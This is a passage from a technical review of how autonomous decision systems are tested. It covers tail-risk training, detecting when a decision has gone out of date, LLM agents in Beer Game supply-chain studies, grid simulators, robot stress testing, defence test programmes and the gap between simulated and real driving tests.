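With β = 5, a case whose loss is twice the threshold gets a weight of 0.99, a case at the threshold gets 0.5, and a case at half the threshold gets 0.08, so easier cases still contribute a little. In use, the forecaster gives a single forecast and the solver solves an ordinary problem, so decisions take no longer than before. Many other methods that reduce tail risk have to solve a harder problem for every decision.

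Mandi and colleagues illustrate the objective with a choice between two routes. Route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 60 on the tenth. Route A's regret is never more than 10 minutes, while Route B's reaches 30, so minimising the CVaR of regret selects Route A. However, Route A's average regret is 9 minutes, compared with 3 for Route B, so avoiding the worst days makes the average trip 6 minutes longer.

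Their second example shows a drawback of the CVaR of regret. It compares Route A, which always takes 30 minutes, with a route that takes 40 minutes on nine days out of ten and 5 minutes on the tenth, when a fast tunnel opens. Route A's regret is 25 minutes on the day the tunnel is open, while the tunnel route's is never more than 10, so the CVaR of regret favours the tunnel route. But the tunnel route averages 36.5 minutes and can take 40, so an ambulance service would presumably choose Route A. The CVaR of regret gives a missed opportunity as much weight as a disaster. For safety, a testbed should therefore score the CVaR of cost, and report the CVaR of regret separately if large missed gains matter.

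In experiments on knapsack, portfolio, route and energy-scheduling problems, the method substantially reduced tail regret on data in which some options have much heavier tails than others. Mandi and colleagues report that it did so without losing performance on standard data. They built some of the benchmarks so that the decision with the lowest average regret differs from the one with the lowest tail regret. In those cases, lower tail regret means higher average regret, as it did for Route A.

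They also prove an upper limit on tail regret in new cases, but the proof assumes those cases come from the same distribution as the training data. The method therefore addresses rare bad decisions under stable conditions and offers no guarantee after a shift. Because the method uses one threshold for all cases, a small group of cases can also dominate the score. If a tenth of days are snowy and all the worst regrets occur on those days, training concentrates on them and the CVaR of regret measures performance on them alone.

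### Detecting that a decision is out of date

No training method covers every shift, so an operator also needs to know when to replace a decision already in use. An alarm for any change in the data would go off for many changes that don't matter. An alarm for rising costs can also go off needlessly, and it can miss changes that do matter. If higher fuel prices add the same amount to the cost of every route, the alarm goes off even though the old route is still the best. If a new bridge shortens another route from 40 minutes to 20, the alarm stays off because the old route still takes 30 minutes, but that route now has a regret of 10 minutes.

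Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, proposed a test in August that estimates regret itself. The test, called RADAR, has three steps:

1. It infers the planner's priorities, such as the balance between cost and speed, by finding the weights that make the old decision look best on the old data.
2. It divides the new data randomly into two halves and computes the best decision for the first half.
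3. It compares the old and new decisions on the second half, and raises an alarm if the old one costs more by a margin that exceeds a chosen tolerance and is too large to be noise.

The two halves are necessary because a decision looks good on the data used to choose it. If the test used the same days for both steps, it would overestimate the regret.

The third step averages the daily difference in cost, subtracts the tolerance, and divides by the standard error. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the test raises an alarm if the result is above 1.645. In the shop, the daily difference in cost between ordering 125.6 and 155.6 averages 64.1 after the shift, with a standard deviation of about 109. If the tolerance is 10 a day, the shop needs about 44 days in the second half for a 95% chance of an alarm, and so 88 days in total, by which time it has lost about 5,600.

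Zheng and colleagues compared RADAR with tests for changes in the data's average, its whole distribution, or the cost of the old decision. In one task, a shop divides its shelf space between clothing, footwear and accessories, and each unit of demand is a picture of a product. A harmless shift replaced some kinds of clothing with others but left demand for each group the same. A harmful shift changed the best division of space but had little effect on the cost of the old one. The table gives the share of 50 trials in which each test raised an alarm.

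| Shift | Strength | RADAR | Average | Distribution | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 6% | 2% | 6% |
| Harmless | 0.3 | 4% | 44% | 90% | 4% |
| Harmless | 0.9 | 6% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Harmful | 0.3 | 14% | 4% | 6% | 2% |
| Harmful | 0.6 | 38% | 4% | 28% | 10% |
| Harmful | 0.9 | 68% | 14% | 66% | 4% |

RADAR was the only test that usually raised no alarm on the harmless shift and often detected the harmful one. Its main advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. On the strongest harmful shift, the test for a change in distribution detected almost as many cases as RADAR, which still missed about a third. With 50 trials, each of these rates is uncertain by up to about 11 percentage points.

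The researchers also applied RADAR to past records from the Atlanta police, who divide the city's 78 patrol areas into six zones. The zone plan took effect in December 2011, and the department replaced it in March 2019 because workloads and response times had become uneven. With a tolerance of 20%, RADAR first raised an alarm in June 2016 and kept raising alarms afterwards. A standard test for changes in the data raised an alarm every time it ran.

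Zheng and colleagues describe June 2016 as an early warning. They cite an earlier analysis in which the variance of workload between zones rose by about 18% in 2017, and note that the new plan reduced workload imbalance by 43%. That reduction shows that a better plan existed by 2019, but nobody knows when the old plan's regret first exceeded 20%. If that happened in 2014, the warning came two years late. A simulated testbed can measure this delay because its organisers know when they introduced the shift.

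A test may raise no alarm because it has too little data, so the absence of an alarm doesn't show that a decision is still good. More data don't always help, because several sets of priorities may explain the old decision equally well, and the regret may be within the tolerance under some and above it under others. In that case somebody has to ask the planner which priorities are right. This is less of a problem for an autonomous system whose objective is written into its software.

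Repeated testing produces more false alarms, and Zheng and colleagues leave explicit control of them to future work. If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate and runs once a week on independent data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%, and even at a 1% rate it is 41%. Overlapping data would reduce these figures, but a test that is reliable when run once can still raise too many false alarms in continuous use.

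### Scoring the monitor and its fallback

A monitor's alarm is useful only if it leads to a better decision. Dai and colleagues want a fallback in place before anyone needs it, so a testbed should score the monitor and the fallback together.

Suppose the shop's fallback is to order 150 units until someone has reviewed the forecast. Under the old conditions, this costs 50.4 a day, 15.3 more than the usual order, so a false alarm costs about 214 if the review takes 14 days. After mean demand rises to 130, the fallback costs 36.7 a day, 62.5 less than the usual order, so each day of delay in detecting the shift costs 62.5.

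| Monitor | Detection delay | False alarms a year | Yearly cost, one shift a year | Yearly cost, one shift in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 10 days | 6 | 1,910 | 1,410 |
| Cautious | 40 days | 1 | 2,714 | 714 |

The sensitive monitor costs less than the cautious one if demand shifts every year, but more if it shifts every five years. Testbed designers can't know how often conditions will change for a particular operator, so they should publish the delay, the false-alarm rate and the two daily costs separately and let operators combine them.

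The average detection delay is misleading if it excludes runs in which the monitor never raised an alarm. A monitor that detects one shift in ten within a day and misses the rest would have an average delay of at most one day. Testers should report the share of shifts detected within fixed periods, such as 10, 30 and 90 days, along with the total regret up to the alarm or the end of the run, whichever comes first.

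False alarms need to be counted on harmless shifts as well as on unchanged data. In the shelf-space task, the test for a change in distribution raised an alarm in 2% of trials with unchanged data but in every trial with the strongest harmless shift. An operator with seasonal demand would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

Experiments should also test the fallback on shifts that its designers didn't expect. If mean demand falls to 70, the usual order of 125.6 costs 55.8 a day and the fallback of 150 costs 80.0, so switching to the fallback raises the cost even though the alarm was correct. The fallback must also be feasible, and an order of 150 isn't if the van holds 110 units. The results should therefore include the fallback's violation rate. They should also include how long it takes to come into effect, especially if that depends on a person who may be unavailable.

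A monitor should also beat a policy of always using the fallback. If mean demand is 130 on more than about one day in five and 100 on the rest, always ordering 150 is cheaper than always ordering 125.6. A monitor that doesn't beat the cheaper of these two fixed policies adds complexity without reducing cost.

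## Experiments with AI agents running a simulated supply chain

In a supply chain, each order affects the ones that follow. Several research groups have tested AI agents under these conditions with the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s.

### Four firms and a three-week delay

A retailer buys beer from a wholesaler, who buys from a distributor, who buys from a factory. Each firm's only decision is how many cases to order each week. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and delivery takes two more weeks. The firms can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. In the standard game, customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that. Each case in stock costs a firm 0.50 a week, and each case it owes its customer costs 1.00.

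This one rise in demand can cause large swings. Suppose the retailer wants to keep 12 cases in stock, so each week it orders what it sold plus whatever would bring stock back to 12. When sales rise to 8, deliveries stay at 4 for three weeks. Stock falls to 8, 4 and then 0, and the retailer orders 12, 16 and 20 cases, because its rule doesn't count the beer already on the way. If the wholesaler ships everything, the retailer's stock reaches 32 cases by week 11 and its orders drop to zero, although customers still buy 8 cases a week. The wholesaler may overreact to these orders in the same way. The growth of order swings from one firm to the next is called the bullwhip effect.

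A test of single answers would miss the problem, because each of the retailer's orders is feasible and the harm comes from the sequence.

### Thirty runs of the same game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to copies of one language model and ran each setup 30 times. They compared the costs with those of 12 groups of Georgia Tech students, more than 100 people in total. Simchi-Levi also co-wrote the agenda that calls for testbeds.

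The table gives average total costs over 20 weeks. A budget limit stops an agent from ordering more than it can pay for. In the set-ups with shared demand, a central program shows all four agents what customers bought that week.

| Model | No help | Budget limit | Shared demand | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11,743 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 | 4,383 | not reported |
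| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 | 1,765 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,235 | 1,559 | 1,063 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 728 | 708 | 678 | 652 |

The student teams' simulated supply chain costs averaged 3,207. The best set-up reduced this by 80%, to 652, while GPT-4o mini without help had costs more than twice the students' average.

Long and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters most, and that firms should look for reasoning ability. The large differences between models support the first point, but the evidence on reasoning is less clear. The paper's appendix lists the Qwen model, which performed best, as Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, an older model without built-in reasoning. If that label is right, the Qwen results count against the recommendation to look for reasoning ability.

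The wording of the instructions also mattered more than the paper suggests. When the researchers told the agents to minimise the weighted average of backlog and holding costs instead of total costs, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44%. They call the effect on advanced models negligible, but their appendix shows that the new wording raised Qwen's average cost by 70%, to 1,236, and GPT-5 mini's by 22%, and lowered Llama 4 Maverick's by 15%.

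Two other models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases. It isn't clear whether a "case" is an order or a whole game, and the difference is large because a 25-week game has 100 orders. If a quarter of orders break a rule, almost no game is free of violations, whereas if a quarter of games contain a violation, and violations are independent, only about 0.3% of orders break a rule.

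### What the student average hides

Eleven student teams had costs between 696 and 8,785, and the researchers excluded a twelfth team with a cost of 208,920. This exclusion improved the students' results, since including that team would have raised their average cost to about 20,350.

Even without it, a few bad games dominate the average. The median team had a cost of 1,735. The best AI set-up had a cost 62% lower than the median team's and only 6% lower than the best student team's. GPT-5 mini without help beat the average student team but not the median one. "Up to 80%" is therefore correct as a comparison of averages, but it is weak evidence of how the agents would do against a competent team.

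Students may be a fair substitute for managers, since Long and colleagues cite earlier research in which the two groups performed similarly in this game. The lack of an ordinary stock-control rule in their results is a bigger gap. The simplest such rule is for each firm to order exactly what its customer ordered. Suppose each firm starts with 12 cases and the factory takes three weeks to brew. When demand rises, each firm's stock falls by 4 cases a week for three weeks, then stays at zero with no backlog. The total cost for the chain is only 156, whether the game lasts 20 weeks or 25.

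This comparison is rough, because the starting stock in Long and colleagues' game may differ. The rule also does well by luck, since 12 cases happen to cover the shortfall exactly. If demand rose again, to 12 a week, every firm would have a permanent backlog, because the rule never orders extra to catch up. But a testbed with one well-known demand pattern should still include such rules, since an agent can outperform most people and still do worse than a simple arithmetic rule.

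### Separating the agents' instability from demand

Long and colleagues also measured how much the total cost varied when only the agents' own randomness changed. In the 20-week game, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) ranged from 13% to 46%. They attribute this range to earlier models, but the 46% belongs to Llama 4 Maverick, one of the newer models they tested.

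GPT-4o mini had the 13% coefficient of variation, but its costs were consistently high. Its standard deviation was about 922 (13% of 7,093), close to Llama 4 Maverick's 957 or so (46% of 2,080). GPT-4o mini's coefficient was lower only because its average cost was so much higher. A testbed should report the standard deviation and the highest cost alongside the coefficient.

Making the game five weeks (25%) longer also nearly doubled average costs, from 2,142 to 3,927 for GPT-5 mini and from 2,080 to 4,026 for Llama 4 Maverick. This disproportionate increase suggests that the chain was becoming less stable.

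Orders can vary because demand varies or because the agents decide differently in the same situation. Suppose demand is equally likely to be calm or busy. In calm games the factory orders 10 cases in half the runs and 30 in the other half, and in busy games it orders 30 or 50 equally often. The total variance of the orders is 200. Half of this comes from the difference between the calm average of 20 and the busy average of 40. The other half remains when every run has the same demand, so it comes from the agents.

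Long and colleagues gave Qwen-3 4B the same demand in all 30 runs. The retailer's orders varied little between runs, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. The variation also grew over time, because a different order in an early week changes the stock and backlog that the agent sees later. Long and colleagues call this growth in run-to-run variation "agent bullwhip". In another test, customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, and the orders still varied in the same way.

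The researchers also analyse a simplified chain in which every firm follows an ordinary ordering rule with random errors. Each firm updates its forecast by giving weight λ to the latest order and 1 − λ to the old forecast, then aims for θ weeks' worth of stock, including beer on order. If the errors at each firm have variance σ², the variance in the orders of the k-th firm is at least

2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

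With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. The retailer's orders have a variance of 2σ² and the factory's at least 56σ², which is at least 28 times as much, even though all four firms make errors of the same size. This model explains why small differences can grow, but it doesn't describe how language models decide, and it allows negative orders.

### What voting, budgets and training changed

A common remedy for random answers is to ask the model several times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and 100 answers per order. The spread between runs did not shrink, and extreme orders remained. Taking the median instead gave similar results. They show this in charts of the orders and don't report costs.

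The failure is surprising, and the simplified model doesn't explain it, because in that model a tenfold cut in error variance cuts the factory's variance tenfold. All runs begin in the same state, so they could separate only if the vote sometimes produced different orders, perhaps because two quantities were about equally popular. Long and colleagues blame the agents' underlying policy, such as overreacting to backlogs. That is plausible, since overreacting could turn a difference of one case into a large one.

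A budget limit worked better, cutting average costs over 20 weeks by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama's coefficient of variation also fell, from 46% to 37%. Qwen's average cost fell by only 3% over 20 weeks, but by 22% over 25 weeks, when extreme orders had more time to build up.

The researchers also trained Qwen-3 4B further with reinforcement learning, using a method called group relative policy optimisation:

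1. Copies of the current model play a group of complete games.
2. For each order, the trainer adds up the costs from that week to the end of the game.
3. It compares this sum with the sums for the same firm and week in the other games.
4. It makes orders with low later costs more likely and those with high later costs less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

For example, if the distributor's later costs in four games are 200, 260, 300 and 440, the average is 300 and the standard deviation is about 88. The four orders score +1.13, +0.45, 0 and −1.59, so training discourages the last one most strongly.

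These are the results for Qwen-3 4B over 25 weeks. The two costs for the budget limit were calculated from the percentage reductions in the paper.

| Set-up | Average cost | Coefficient of variation | Highest cost in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Budget limit | about 1,236 | 12% | about 1,566 |
| Training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Training reduced the average cost by 40% and the highest by 52%. Every trained run cost less than the best student team, whose cost was 1,583 over 25 weeks. The budget limit alone made costs about as consistent as training did, and adding it to the trained model brought only a small further gain.

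Thirty runs is a small sample for estimating the tail. A disaster with a 5% chance per run has about a 21% chance of never occurring in 30 runs, and CVaR at the 5% level would average only the worst one and a half runs.

The budget limit also depends on knowing demand in advance, because the researchers set it at twice total customer demand. Customers buy 184 cases in 25 weeks, so at a price of 1 per case an agent could order 368. If demand rose to 20 a week instead of 8, customers would want 436 cases, and the limit that prevented panic orders would also stop agents from ordering enough to meet demand. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a limit is hard to set when demand is uncertain.

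The trained model faced a mild distribution shift. It trained on random demand with a stable average within each game, then was tested on the standard jump in demand from 4 to 8. All 30 test runs used this one demand pattern, so they show how the trained agents handle their own randomness, but not how they handle a range of new conditions.

Training a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs did worse than no training. The successful version also scored each order by the firm's own later costs, and this worked better than using the whole chain's costs. The main difference was that all four firms trained one shared model, which learned from every position in the chain. Firms might therefore need to pool their experience more than they need a common objective, although Long and colleagues conclude that training depends on access to costs across the whole chain.

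### A second group's Beer Game

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran an independent study with different models and random demand of 0 to 8 cases a week. Each game lasted 20 weeks, and they repeated each set-up 32 times. The study tests some of the same claims but isn't a direct replication. The table shows average total costs when one model played all four roles.

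| Model | Firms see only their own stock | Firms see all stock and backlogs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 751 | 585 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 487 | 407 |
| GPT-4.1 | 642 | 586 |
| GPT-5 | 567 | 412 |

The reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, each did better than the other models from its developer, which supports Long and colleagues' view of reasoning. With every model, orders still varied more further up the chain. Jiang and colleagues also found that the agents gave too little weight to beer already on order, as the retailer did in the earlier example.

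The two studies differ on whether sharing information helps. Long and colleagues report that data on stock and deliveries in transit helped little and often made the swings worse. In Jiang and colleagues' game, sharing stock and backlog data cut costs by 9% to 27%. Part of this reduction may come from the instructions, because agents given shared data were also told to make "globally optimal decisions", while those without it were told to rely on their own situation.

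Without shared data, replacing the wholesaler, distributor or factory agent with a stronger model lowered that firm's own costs but raised the total for the chain. A testbed that scored only the firm under test would count this as an improvement. *CoffeeBench* (2026) has this weakness. It simulates a coffee supply chain of six firms over 90 days. The tested model runs one roaster, a fixed model runs the other five firms, and the score is the roaster's net income. This design makes models easy to compare, but the benchmark should also report the income of the whole chain.

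Jiang and colleagues tested a simple rule that adjusts stock to recent demand and found no statistically significant growth in order swings. They count this against the rule because they want to simulate human behaviour. The result is an advantage for an operator who wants a stable supply chain, though Jiang and colleagues don't report the rule's cost.

Language models may also be poor substitutes for people in a testbed. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated nine operations experiments, including a Beer Game study, with models such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. The models often reproduced the average effects found in people but not the spread of people's decisions, including the extremes. A test that used language models to play human suppliers could therefore leave out the panic orders that an autonomous agent most needs to handle. The study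 did not include reasoning models.

### A two-stage chain with uncertain deliveries

The Beer Game has fixed delays and, in its standard form, one change in demand. Dai and colleagues write out a smaller model, with a plant and a distribution centre, that allows for more kinds of trouble. Demand, delivery times and the plant's capacity are all uncertain. In each period,

plant stock next period = plant stock + production − shipments

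centre's stock − backlog next period = centre's stock − backlog + arrivals − demand

Production can't exceed capacity, and the plant can't ship more than it has. The centre can't have stock and a backlog at the same time. If the plant has 20 cases, makes 30 and ships 35, it has 15 left. If the centre has 10 cases, receives 25 from earlier shipments and faces demand for 40, it ends with no stock and a backlog of 5. The total cost is the sum of the costs of production, stock at both sites and backlog. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest cost under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set.

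This model can simulate shifts that the standard Beer Game can't. If the plant ships 30 cases a day and the delivery time rises from two days to four, nothing arrives for two days and the centre falls 60 cases behind. A tester could also check every step against the constraints. But one policy controls both sites, so the model leaves out the misunderstandings between separate agents that made the Beer Game unstable. Dai and colleagues presented the model as an illustration and ran no experiment on it. A useful testbed would combine the model's uncertain deliveries and capacity with the Beer Game's separate firms.

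They also suggest a monitor that compares the recent variance of upstream orders with the variance of demand. If the ratio exceeds a limit, the system falls back on a conservative rule that restores stock to a fixed level, and if the problem persists, a person must approve further orders. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for language models that manage stock, also measures order swings as a ratio between neighbouring firms. Such ratios need care. If customers buy exactly 4 cases a week, the variance of demand is zero and Dai and colleagues' ratio is undefined, even if the agents' orders swing wildly.

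A real supply chain also runs only once, so its records can't show how differently the same agents might have acted. An operator can partly address this by sending today's stock and order data to the model many times and comparing the answers. This reveals unstable decisions before they take effect, but only a simulator can show how their effects would build up along the chain.

### Longer simulations and power grids

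Newer simulations add more realistic disturbances. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has agents run up to four online shops for a simulated year, with 6,886 products and 576 suppliers based on data from the Chinese platforms Taobao and Tmall. Its calendar includes promotions, natural disasters and supply shocks. The negotiating rules and events are the same in every run and only the wording of messages changes, so most differences between runs come from the agent, as in the fixed-demand Beer Game.

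The simulation also gives agents a chance to learn from experience. In 8,647 purchases, a model rebought an item from the same honest supplier, but the 16 models showed no clear sign of negotiating lower prices as the year went on. *RetailBench* (2026), which adds delayed deliveries, ageing stock, returns and customer reviews, also concludes that current agents are far from stable over long periods.

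Power engineers also have closed-loop simulators, such as Grid2Op, which calculates how electricity flows through a network after each control action. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) uses it to test controllers on a grid with 59 transmission lines and 37 loads. Lines have heat limits, generators can change output only gradually, and demand varies randomly. A run ends after 200 steps, or earlier if unresolved overloads make the grid collapse. *PowerZooJax* (2026) is another benchmark for training power-system controllers by reinforcement learning.

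The loop matters as much in a grid as in a supply chain, because an action that relieves one line can overload another. Random demand isn't a distribution shift if the controller trained on the same random process. To test a shift, organisers would have to change something between training and testing, such as the amount of solar power or which lines are out of service. Runs of 200 steps are also short. A controller with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of making the grid collapse at each step would complete about 98% of them.

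## Records from test programmes and from systems in service

A simulation contains only the faults and disturbances that somebody has put into it. Engineers have also tested working robots, vehicles and grid software. Regulators and insurers keep records of systems in public use.

### Corrupted messages in working robots

*Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) describes five years of tests with ASTAA (Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures), a tool that feeds faulty data to a robot's software. The team tested 17 systems, including humanoid robots, factory arms and vehicles for land, sea and air. Because of confidentiality, the published analysis covers only 11 projects, with more than 150 bugs among them.

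A robot's software usually consists of several programs that exchange messages about speed, position and obstacles. The tester first writes safety rules, such as that the robot must not move while its emergency stop is on. ASTAA then changes selected messages while the robot runs, for example by replacing a speed reading with an impossible value. It leaves all other messages unaltered, so the robot keeps reacting to its surroundings and the test remains closed-loop. A monitor checks the rules throughout.

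One robot sped up indefinitely when its speed reading was "not a number", a value that computers use for undefined results. Any "greater than" comparison with this value is false, so the check for exceeding the speed limit never triggered. Another vehicle could break its speed limit only in reverse, because its speed was then negative and therefore below any positive limit. A third program reduced angles by repeated subtraction and hung when the angle was large enough.

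ASTAA also showed that a robot arm could swing into its own base. The developers dismissed the input that caused this as implausible. A few weeks later they triggered the fault by accident and seriously damaged an expensive tool on the end of the arm. They then fixed the fault.

About 69% of the bugs made a program crash or hang. This share is a poor guide to how robots fail, because some systems came without written safety rules, and testers could detect little else in those. A testbed that doesn't define its constraints will likewise mostly find crashes. In one system that did have written safety rules, 64% of the bugs broke a rule without any crash or hang.

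One wrong value in one field of one message was enough to trigger 42% of the bugs. For 133 bugs, the researchers could determine whether ordinary messages were also needed. Of these, 74 appeared only if such messages had first brought the robot into the right state or kept it running afterwards. A test that sent only isolated inputs would have missed those 74.

Simple guardrails would have stopped most of these bugs. Rejecting impossible values would have prevented 58, and checking that related values agree would have prevented another 40. Only 14 would have got past such checks.

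These results are old, most of the systems were prototypes, and the faults are mainly ordinary programming errors, not bad decisions by a learned model. NREC's *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems*, a page from the Carnegie Mellon centre that developed ASTAA, claims that ASTAA finds problems that extended field testing is unlikely to uncover. That is plausible, but Hutchison and colleagues had no data to compare ASTAA with other methods.

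### Aircraft, an army vehicle and a submarine

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme also called Assured Autonomy years before Dai and colleagues' agenda. In its August 2017 briefing, DARPA asked for monitors to enforce hard safety limits and others to detect shifts in the data. It also asked for assurance cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) that could be re-evaluated while the system runs.

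The briefing gave an illustrative target of cutting the physical trials needed for assurance by a factor of 1,000, from between 10,000 and 100,000 to between 10 and 100. Even 100 trials without a failure would only bound the failure probability at about 3%, so almost all the assurance would have to come from proofs, simulations and monitors.

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes three demonstrations from the first phase, which lasted 18 months:

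- A small Boeing test aircraft taxied on an airfield. When a monitor detected an obstacle, the aircraft went around it. When noise or an obstruction spoiled the camera picture, the aircraft stopped until it could continue safely.
- An army vehicle followed a planned path around obstacles. Its software sorted laser readings into "ground" and "not ground", using a learned method with mathematically verified properties.
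- An undersea vehicle inspected a structure on the seafloor without having seen a map of the area, and combined what would usually have taken several missions into one.

The programme's website, Assured Autonomy, also reports that one team simulated a defect in a learned component on Boeing's platform and showed that a monitor could intervene. Simulating a defect is a good way to test a monitor because the tester knows when the alarm should go off.

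DARPA's account doesn't give the number of runs, failures or false alarms, so it shows that these methods can work but not how often they do. It lists better coverage of hazards and robustness to environmental changes as work for the next phase. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, a later record, reports that the programme had released its tools to researchers but that challenges remained for machine learning in safety-critical systems.

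The taxiing aircraft also had an unusually convenient fallback, because it could stop. By contrast, a shop that stops ordering runs out of stock, and a grid controller that stops acting may let an overload spread.

### What the US defence guidebook asks of testers

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) collects methods for testing military systems that act physically and independently. It excludes business systems and decision aids that do not physically act, so it would not cover software that only places orders.

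The guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, traffic, opponents and teammates could combine into billions or trillions of situations. It therefore recommends choosing test cases that cover more of these situations instead of repeating the same ones. One method is to search automatically for conditions where a system's behaviour changes rapidly, then prioritise those conditions in real-world tests. In failure-path testing, testers deliberately cause faults such as a lost network connection and check that the system recovers or fails safely.

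Of the guidebook's methods, runtime assurance is the closest to a guardrail. A separate, deterministic program monitors the system and can take over to bring it to a safe state. This lets testers try riskier situations, but the guidebook warns that it is hard to define the boundary of safe operation and to check it in real time.

It also recommends growth curves, which track failures as developers improve a system. A common model assumes that total failures grow as a power of test time. If a system has failed 40 times after 1,000 hours and 60 times after 2,000, then under this model each doubling of test time multiplies the total by 1.5, giving 90 failures by 4,000 hours. At 2,000 hours, the system would be failing about once every 57 hours, compared with an average of once every 33 hours since testing began.

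Such a forecast assumes that conditions stay the same, and the guidebook notes that most of these models don't account for environmental changes. A curve from summer tests could therefore look excellent but give no information about winter. The guidebook is not a directive and doesn't claim that its methods are sufficient.

### Attacks on energy models

The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) introduced the Mjölnir testbed in April 2026. Utilities and vendors can upload AI models for grid operations or planning and run simulated attacks on them. The results show how likely a model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely or to leak sensitive data, and how it performs when something has failed or been compromised. Because the tests are comparable across models, a utility can see which model is more robust and by how much.

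Stormbreaker extends this work to language models and agents. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), users can change one component at a time, such as the instructions, the tools or the environment, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario harder until the model fails. Changing one component at a time is sensible given results like those of Wang and colleagues, where the same model's feasibility rate changed by up to 26 percentage points when it ran in different software.

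The table compares these programmes with the three measurements that Dai and colleagues requested.

| Programme | Constraint violations | Rare failures | Decisions after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTAA | Checks safety rules during each run | Finds failures caused by faulty inputs, without estimating their frequency | Not measured |
| DARPA's programme | Monitors enforce hard limits | Searches for failures in simulation and demonstrates responses on real vehicles | Detects some changed inputs, but reports no regret |
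| Defence guidebook | Recommends a separate safety program | Recommends boundary searches and failure-path tests | Recommends tracking incorrect decisions over time |
| Mjölnir | Estimates the chance of unsafe behaviour under attack | Tests deliberate attacks | Measures performance under attack, but announces no measure of regret |

The clearest gap is in the last column. An attack is one kind of changed condition, but a model that resists it may still plan poorly after an ordinary change in demand. None of the four reports an equivalent of CVaR either, so a utility could learn that a model fails more often without learning how expensive its worst failures are.

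### Do simulated failures happen on a track?

Most of these programmes rely on simulation to choose or replace physical tests. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a simulator can give false confidence by missing failures that happen in reality, or raise false alarms by producing failures that don't.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), which DARPA's programme partly funded, is one of the few studies that measured both. The researchers built a detailed digital copy of a California test track from laser scans and photographs. They simulated a self-driving car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed at 1 metre per second, hesitated and walked on.

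The researchers varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they paused. For each combination, a program computed a safety margin. If the car must stay at least 2 metres away, for example, a closest approach of 2.4 metres gives a margin of +0.4 and one of 1.5 metres gives −0.5. The researchers then picked representative safe and unsafe cases and repeated them on the real track with the real car and a pedestrian dummy.

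Five of the eight track runs based on unsafe simulations (62.5%) were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Those eight runs came from only two test cases. Of the runs based on safe simulations, 93.3% were safe, and none ended in a collision.

Five of the eight runs were unsafe, which is encouraging for finding failures because a tester who picked cases at random would rarely get that many. But the eight runs were repeats of two cases, so they are not independent. Even if they were, they would be compatible with a true rate of unsafe runs anywhere from about 25% to 92%.

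The simulated passes matter more for assurance. Suppose a simulator labels 100 cases out of 10,000 as unsafe and these percentages apply to both groups. About 63 of the 100 would be unsafe on the track, along with about 660 of the 9,900 that passed. More than 90% of the real failures would then be cases that had passed in simulation. A testbed has to measure the true share, which could be far lower because the simulated passes run on the track were not a random sample of all simulated passes.

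Repeated simulations of the same case also differed from each other, because the car's software did not always behave the same way. These differences were smaller than those between simulation and track.

The result covers one car, one junction and one kind of pedestrian, with a simulator from 2020. Newer simulators look more realistic, but that alone does not show that a car will brake at the same moment in simulation as in reality. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared four ways of testing a small-scale vehicle and found that failures do not always transfer from one to another. Mixed-reality testing, which combines a physical vehicle with virtual elements, made what the vehicle perceived more realistic. This supports including real hardware in tests, although results from a small vehicle may not carry over to a full-size car.

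Evidence of this kind is still scarce relative to the amount of research. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. About three-quarters proposed ways to reduce the gap, but only 61 reported measurements from more than one of four areas (perception, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes). A study can show that simulated images are more realistic without showing that test verdicts are more accurate.

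These results include no comparable study of a supply chain. An operator could run one cheaply by replaying past weeks in the simulator with the same orders and disruptions, then comparing the simulated stock and backlog with the records. This would test the simulator only on decisions that people made, so the operator would still need small live trials for unusual orders.

### Crash records of driverless taxis

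Driverless taxis provide some of the best data on any autonomous system in service, because crashes are reported, mileage is known and the results can be compared with those of human drivers.

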